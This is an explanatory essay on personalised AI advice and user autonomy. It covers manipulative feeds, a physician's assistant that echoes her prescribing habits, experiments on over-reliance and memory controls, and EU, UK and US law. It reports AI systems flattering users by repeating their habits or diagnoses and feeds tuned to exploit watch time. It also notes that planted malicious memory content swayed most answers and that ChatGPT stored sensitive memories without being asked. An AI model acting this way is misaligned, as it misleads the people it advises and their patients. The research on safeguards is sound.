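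A bored man opens a video app at midnight. The system has recorded that at this hour he watches longest when one short clip follows another, so it shows him more of them. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that a system may fail to distinguish people's real interests from a compulsion to keep watching, which can leave users feeling regret or anger. For Klenk, the feed is manipulative because it selects clips for their effect on watch time. Susser and colleagues' definition fits less well, since it requires intention and perhaps no engineer decided to exploit boredom. The man may also know what the app does and still keep watching.

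When someone stays up for two hours on a recommendation feed, whether he loses autonomy depends partly on what he wanted from the evening. If he meant to sleep and regrets staying up, the feed undermined his self-control. If he wanted two hours of mindless entertainment and is content the next day, it's hard to say that he acted against his values, even though the feed worked in the same way.

The woman in the third case saw her father run out of money in old age. She asks an assistant whether to buy an annuity, which pays a regular income for life, and the assistant builds its answer around her fear of ending up like him. Her fear is relevant to the decision because an annuity protects people against outliving their savings. If the assistant mentions her worry and explains how an annuity would address it, she can assess the argument. Susser and colleagues would object if the assistant used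 her fear without her noticing, for example by describing poverty in vivid detail just before giving the price.

Klenk judges the framing by the assistant's reason for choosing it. One test is whether the assistant would still bring up her father if his story counted against the product, for example if he had put everything into an annuity that failed to keep up with inflation. The stock advisers described earlier would fail this test, since they used facts about people's lives to support whichever ranking the researchers had assigned. The woman can't run the test herself because she sees only one answer, and an honest adviser could write the same sentence as one paid to sell annuities.

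The physician's AI assistant recommends drug A because she usually prescribes it. She would struggle to detect this influence, but Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation, because nobody intends it and it doesn't target a weakness. Klenk might call it manipulation if the assistant's function were to keep her satisfied and it repeated her habit for that purpose. The assistant keeps adjusting to her, as a hypernudge does, but nobody is steering her towards a choice they prefer.

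Her preference for A is also authentic, at least for patients with healthy kidneys. But she mistakes her own habit for independent advice, and this reduces her competence. She can therefore lose some autonomy without anyone manipulating her.

### Autonomy within a field of skill

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) offer an explanation for such losses in *Autonomy by Design*. They examine domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own actions within a particular field of skill. A physician could lose some of this autonomy at work and still be fully autonomous as a parent or voter.

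Buijsman and colleagues argue, in part, that AI systems rarely show signs of failure. Skilled people know when to stop trusting a tool. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to pause an MRI scan when a patient stops holding their breath, because the images will be inaccurate. But an AI system can be badly wrong while displaying high confidence. They think this harms metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. A user who feels certain when she should be doubtful can't tell which of her decisions further her aims.

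Tailoring could remove one of the few warning signs that remain, because a recommendation that fits a physician's habits will seldom surprise her.

Buijsman and colleagues also argue that AI can change people's values without their noticing. They suggest that a change in values is authentic only if the person could become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her deepest commitments. They cite an experiment in which people who classified medical images with help from a biased AI kept making more errors than other participants after the AI was removed.

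In another experiment they cite, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased for or against social media. Their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to follow the model's bias. Only 10% of people whose existing opinion matched the bias noticed it, compared with 30% of those whose opinion it contradicted. A personalised assistant would often match its user's opinion, which could make its influence harder to notice, though it would also have less room to change that opinion.

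This is weak evidence that AI changes people's values. Misclassifying an image is an error of judgement, and an opinion about social media may not be a deep commitment. Neither experiment tested whether personalisation made a difference. Buijsman and colleagues also cite Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation of political recommendations, but it involved no real users.

The awareness condition also has a problem. If it requires only that people could in principle notice a change, almost every change counts as authentic, because someone could always show the physician her old prescriptions. If it requires that people would be likely to notice the change in practice, much of ordinary medical training fails too, since junior doctors probably absorb many attitudes from senior ones without realising it.

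Buijsman and colleagues think some losses of autonomy may be acceptable. For example, a programmer might gradually lose the ability to write code alone but produce better software with an AI. They regard losing control over one's decisions and values as much more serious.

### What if the advice is accurate?

Signs that an AI assistant is wrong matter less when it is rarely wrong. Suppose a physician always follows an assistant that answers 85 of 100 clinical questions correctly. A perfect warning system could prevent 15 mistakes. If the assistant answered 99 correctly, the warnings could prevent only one. Relying on an assistant that accurate can be a competent decision, much as people sensibly trust a thermometer without understanding how it works.

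But the mistakes may be concentrated in certain kinds of cases, which an average error rate does not show. AI systems become less reliable on cases unlike their training data, as Buijsman and colleagues note, so the one mistake in a hundred might nearly always involve an unusual patient. A physician who mainly treated older people with weak kidneys could then face an error rate far higher than 1%, and she could not tell this from the answers.

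A more accurate assistant could also make its user lose skill faster, because she has less reason to practise. This matters most if she sometimes has to work without it. Buijsman and colleagues describe students who gave each other more specific and relevant feedback with AI prompts, then did significantly worse when the prompts were removed.

The concern about values would remain even if every answer were accurate, because facts alone don't settle a preference-sensitive decision. An assistant might always put survival figures first and side effects last. After a year of using it, the physician may give more weight to survival and less to comfort than before, without having read anything false. If someone pointed this out, she might be dismayed, or she might decide that she had previously undervalued survival. By the standard of reflective endorsement, only the first reaction would suggest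 a loss of autonomy. Patients who cared more about comfort might have good reason to object in either case.

### Advice that widens choice

Relevant advice can also increase autonomy. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that people with limited time and attention may find it easier to act on their own goals when a system filters out irrelevant options. They add that autonomy can't require freedom from all influence, because people's choices always depend partly on their surroundings. A suggestion can help people express what they care about, narrow their options enough that they can weigh the reasons for each, or introduce something they would never have considered.

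Someone with a free evening can't seriously consider a million films, and the physician can't read every new trial about the conditions she treats. If a literature alert sent her the trial of B because many of her patients have weak kidneys, it would give her a choice that she previously had only in theory.

Leaving people to set up everything themselves also has drawbacks. In *Responsible Personalisation*, which concerns robots, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) note that customisation takes effort and disadvantages people who lack the expertise, time or confidence to adjust the settings.

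Some choices matter to people partly because they make them themselves. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to pick the pictures for his own walls even if an art expert might do it better. Few people feel that way about the order of their search results, and someone might gladly let an assistant choose dinner so they have more time to think about changing careers.

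People may want to decide for themselves which choices to hand over. The physician might be happy for her assistant to sort papers and format letters but want to choose between drugs A and B herself. That preference may not be clear from her habits, because she can accept a suggested letter or a suggested drug with one click.

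## Which safeguards work, and what does the law require?

A physician can accept a suggested drug with one click, and some safeguards add a step before that click. Others change what an assistant stores about users, what a feed shows them or what companies may do with their data. Each addresses a different failure, and researchers have tested few of them on personalised advice.

| Failure | Safeguard | Tests so far |
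|---|---|---|
| People follow wrong advice | Recording one's own judgement first, prompts to reflect, help only where it improves decisions | Several experiments, none with tailored advice |
| The answer repeats the user's habit | A second answer without the user's profile | Apparently none on people's decisions |
| Notes are wrong, old or unwanted | Inspecting, correcting and deleting memory | Tests of memory systems, but little on users |
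| A feed becomes narrow | Steering the algorithm towards balanced news | A month-long experiment on YouTube |
| Someone steers the user covertly | Labels, warnings and legal bans | Mixed results for labels and warnings |

### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read about classroom situations and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer was correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. In one situation, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI recommendation treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement.

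One group recorded an answer, saw the AI's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. A second group saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Six of the 12 recommendations were misleading.

| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct with misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

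When the AI's advice was misleading, people who saw it before making their own judgement did worse than the group without AI, while people who made their own judgement first did about as well as that group.

Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong. In this experiment, judging first gained 16.2 percentage points with misleading advice and lost 1.0 with good advice. If p is the share of advice that is misleading, judging first raises accuracy when:

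16.2 × p > 1.0 × (1 − p)

Judging before seeing the advice helps overall when more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. But this threshold depends on how much judging first hurts when the advice is right, which is very uncertain. The loss may be zero, in which case judging first would always help, or as large as 12 points at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, which would raise the threshold above 40%. There could be a loss because people who commit to an answer may find it harder to give up, even when the advice is right.

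In the experiment, the group that saw the advice first spent slightly more time on the task, partly because it had a separate review step, so the result doesn't show that judging first takes longer. In a busy clinic, though, writing down a judgement before every question would be a real burden.

Everyone who saw a given version received the same recommendation text. With a personalised assistant, it also matters whether the model has access to the person's first judgement. Everett and colleagues found that a model given a clinician's diagnoses often repeats them, so the physician should record her choice where the assistant can't access it. Even then, if she writes down drug A and the assistant recommends A because of its note about her, judging first won't reveal the mistake.

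### Prompts that make people reflect

Recording a judgement first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people stop and think before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety-critical work such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". It describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be mistaken. The designs that reduced over-reliance most were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome.

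Such prompts don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such prompts failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The prompts helped least with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who can stop responding to warnings when they get too many. Physicians who see a prompt before every prescription might soon click through it without thinking.

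Explanations are less disruptive, but they can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the exact table on patients with weak kidneys might therefore help the physician more than three paragraphs of reasoning.

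### Help that depends on the person's errors

Personalisation can itself be a safeguard if it decides when to offer help. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool called Modiste that learns which form of help each person needs. For a new question x, it estimates the person's chance of error with each form of help, A, and chooses the form with the lowest estimate:

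chosen help = the A that minimises r̂(x, A)

The more successful version estimates r̂ from the most similar questions the person has already answered. If someone gets 4 in 10 biology questions wrong alone but 1 in 10 wrong with a language model's answer, Modiste would show the answer. If the same person gets 1 in 10 mathematics questions wrong alone but 3 in 10 wrong with the model's answer, Modiste would hide it. Modiste also tries each form of help occasionally to collect data, as recommender systems do.

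In one test, 30 people identified animals in images alone, with a model's prediction, or with the consensus of several human annotators. The researchers had corrupted some images so that each kind of help failed on certain animals. This version of Modiste made significantly fewer errors than any single form of help, and fewer than a policy that gave everyone the same help for the same image.

Another 50 people answered questions on four subjects, with or without a language model's answers. Most did better with the model's answers, so Modiste only matched the results of always showing them. Personalising the help was useful when people's strengths varied and the help was unreliable in different areas.

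Only 5 or 10 people used each version in these tests. Modiste also needs the right answer after every question, but a physician choosing between two drugs may not know it for months. Practice cases with known answers could provide some of that data. Modiste learns only from whether the user's decisions were right, so unlike a system trained on clicks or ratings, it isn't rewarded for pleasing the user.

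### A second answer without the profile

The physician could also ask her question twice, once with her profile and once without it. She can already do this in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which let users switch memory off (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *What should AI forget?*). But that takes time, and she would need to suspect a problem first. An assistant could instead generate both answers and show the one without her profile only when the recommendations differ. No published experiment seems to have tested whether asking with and without a profile improves people's decisions.

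The second answer would have to leave out the physician's habits but keep the patient's circumstances. If it also left out the patient's weak kidneys, both answers might recommend A, and their agreement would mean little.

Comparing the two answers can reveal only mistakes caused by the profile, not those caused by a model's general sycophancy or the limits of the question. Answers also vary by chance, so a developer would need several of each kind to be confident that the profile caused a difference.

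### Memory that people can correct

If an assistant's notes are wrong, the obvious remedy is to let people see and change them. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when users make requests in conversation. They asked each system what it had stored, and made 100 requests to delete a fact and 164 to change one. A deletion or change counted as successful only if it affected what the system later recalled.

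| System | Score for describing its memory | Deletions that worked | Changes that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 84.0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Mem0 | 80.7% | 0% | 2.4% |
| HippoRAG | 81.6% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Letta | 65.9% | 19% | 3.7% |
| MilaMem, the researchers' prototype | 82.6% | 47% | 3.0% |

If the physician told one of these systems that she no longer preferred drug A, it would probably keep using the old note. HippoRAG, for instance, deletes a memory only if the request contains its exact text. The researchers connected every system through a common interface that may not expose all of each system's features, and language models scored most of the tests. A delete button in a commercial product could work much better, and Goel and colleagues recommend that developers provide such direct controls.

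People could also set rules for what a system may store or use. When a rule withheld sensitive memories unless the task clearly needed them, MilaMem disclosed something inappropriate in 31.8% of tasks, down from 57.6%, and 70.1% of its answers were helpful, down from 74.9%. Under rules about what to store, it later recalled at most 15.6% of the forbidden facts, but it also failed to recall about 15.5% of the permitted ones. A physician who banned notes about her favourite drugs might also lose some notes she wanted.

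Memory also needs protection from outsiders. Misleading or malicious content that the researchers planted in MilaMem's memory influenced 60% of answers. Screening memories both before storage and before use reduced this to 11%.

Xu and colleagues point out that current products let users keep a conversation out of memory by choosing a temporary chat, but users must do so at the start, often before they know what they will reveal. Users can delete notes later, but they have to find them first. The researchers identified 15 categories of information that people wanted an assistant to forget, based on 179 incidents reported by 146 users. Their prototype, FENCE, lets users select categories in advance. It keeps any conversation that involves those categories out of memory, although the assistant can still use the information during that conversation.

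Fifteen people tried both FENCE and ordinary deletion, and described FENCE as more usable and trustworthy. The small study measured their impressions, not the quality of later advice. Dash and colleagues instead trained models to reword a user's question before it reaches the assistant. More than 94% of the reworded questions prevented the system from linking sensitive information to the user, while largely keeping the question's meaning.

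### Changing the feed or persuading the viewer

Changing the data a feed's algorithm receives can work better than appealing to the viewer. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users to install a browser extension for a month, and analysed data from the 1,188 who used YouTube enough during the study.

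For one group, the extension played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes for two weeks while the browser was open. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel. YouTube counted them as part of the person's viewing history. A second group saw banners about the benefits of news, with a link to YouTube's news section. A third group saw no change.

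| News as a share of videos watched | Week before | During the two weeks | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden news videos | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |
| Banners | 4.2% | 4.3% | No significant effect |
| No change | 4.2% | 3.6% | Comparison group |

The hidden videos also moved the average political slant of recommendations towards the centre, and people didn't use YouTube less. However, the extra news had no detectable effect on political participation, polarisation or the accuracy of people's beliefs, though a more balanced feed may be worth having for its own sake.

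The result also complicates the case for openness, because the banners left the choice to viewers and had no effect, while the hidden videos worked without asking them. Participants had agreed to take part in a study, but a platform that did this to everyone would be deciding that people should watch more news. Yu and colleagues defend that aim by comparing news to oatmeal and entertainment to ice cream, but someone who uses YouTube only for guitar lessons might reasonably disagree. Letting users choose the algorithm's aim would avoid much of the problem.

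### The limits of notices and settings

Awareness alone is a weak defence. People in the stock-ranking experiment felt the AI's influence and still moved towards its ranking, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly change what book buyers chose. A notice that an answer "uses your memories" would be even weaker if it didn't specify which memory changed which recommendation.

Settings help only people who use them. Dash and colleagues studied the records of 80 ChatGPT users and found that only 25 had ever asked it to save or change a memory. In the X experiment, about three-quarters of users were on the algorithmic feed before it began, although a chronological one was available. Some of them surely preferred it, so that figure doesn't measure how many people simply kept the default.

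*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators require developers to let users inspect and edit an AI agent's memory, and forbid them from hiding the controls deep in a menu. This would make the controls easier to find, but it wouldn't give a busy physician time to review the agent's memory.

### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, which store information from their users and spread it to the public. Under Article 27, platforms must explain "in plain and intelligible language, the main parameters used in their recommender systems", as quoted in the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*. The explanation must cover why the system suggests certain information. If a platform offers several ways to rank content, it must let users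 switch between them easily at any time.

Article 38 adds that very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. These companies must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including any that arise from the design of their recommenders (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

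The duty to explain doesn't require platforms to list every parameter or its exact weight, according to the law firm Freshfields' *DSA decoded # 10* (2026). A platform could truthfully say that it uses "your past activity" without revealing that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. Article 38 also doesn't require platforms to make the version without profiling the default.

Courts and regulators have begun to address such choices. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users who had chosen a feed without profiling on that feed when they reopened Facebook or Instagram. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps kept returning people to the profiled feed. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, breached the DSA.

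The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act, which would address manipulative design and unfair personalisation in consumer markets. Its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act doesn't yet create any duties.

### Manipulation and oversight under the AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

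The ban on manipulative techniques can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. This makes it broader than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires intention, but the ban is also narrower because it requires significant harm. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's introductory text, adds that common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

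*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI website, criticised the draft law's focus on subliminal techniques and asked lawmakers to count harm to people's time and autonomy. The final text covers more techniques, but a loss of autonomy alone is unlikely to count as significant harm, so a feed that keeps a bored person awake for two hours would be hard to ban. The case would be stronger against a betting app that detected signs of compulsive gambling and used them to time its offers. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *AI-Driven Hyper-Personalisation* (2025), expects such targeting to attract attention under consumer and AI laws.

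Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias and questions whether awareness is enough. Experimental evidence supports this doubt, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did much worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors.

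These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out:

| High-risk systems | New date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

A recruiter's ranking tool would normally fall into the first group. Clinical software could fall into the second if it legally counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A general assistant that a physician uses at work may fall into neither.

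### Automated decisions and data rights

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated when no human intervenes. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore usually doesn't cover a physician's decision to prescribe a drug after reading an AI assistant's answer. Whether it applies is less clear if she almost always follows the assistant. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated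 decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The GDPR also gives people the right to obtain, correct and sometimes erase their personal data. These rights apply whether or not a human makes the final decision, but correcting a note does little good if the system keeps using the old one.

### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR's wording after leaving the EU. The regulator's guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, describes a solely automated decision as "totally automated". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more such decisions if people can challenge them and ask for human intervention, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records.

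The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22 or the DSA's rules on recommenders. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This encourages developers to provide the citations that physicians need, but a citation can seem to support a wrong answer. It also wouldn't necessarily reveal that the assistant chose its sources to match a physician's habits.

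### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: human agency, faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. The models should normally treat instructions as the clearest evidence of what people value, and use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation.

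By that standard, the physician's AI assistant should mention the trial of drug B. The physician wants the right treatment for her patient, and the question she has just asked is better evidence of her intent than her habit of prescribing A. But the Model Spec sets goals for training and doesn't guarantee that a model will meet them, and a user can't easily check whether it does.

ChatGPT's memory feature has differed from OpenAI's descriptions of it. Zaman and Hoque quote the company's help page from around February 2026: "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Yet ChatGPT had created nearly all the memories in their study without being asked. Dash and colleagues note that OpenAI's policy was also not to store sensitive information unless a user asked, although a third of their participants had health information in memory. Users could delete these memories, so they had some control,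 but mostly after ChatGPT had saved them.

### What the physician's patient could do

Suppose the physician works in the EU and her assistant recommends A because of its old note. The DSA's rules on recommenders probably don't apply, because a private answer to one physician isn't a feed on an online platform. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if she considers the answer and makes the decision herself.

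The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers harm to people other than the person manipulated, so harm to the patient could count. But an assistant that repeats the physician's habit is hard to describe as using a manipulative or deceptive technique. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if the maker of A had paid for an assistant that secretly exploited her distrust of new drugs. If the assistant counted as a high-risk medical device, its provider would have to support human oversight from August 2028, which includes enabling the physician to remain aware that she might rely too much on it. Article 14 doesn't expressly require the provider to warn her that the assistant might be following her own habits too closely.

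The doctor could ask to see the note about her prescribing habits and correct it. Her patient could ask for his own data, but he would normally have no right to see the note because it is her personal data. She would still be responsible under medical liability law for a careless prescription, but to bring a claim, he would first have to find out that B had been the safer choice.
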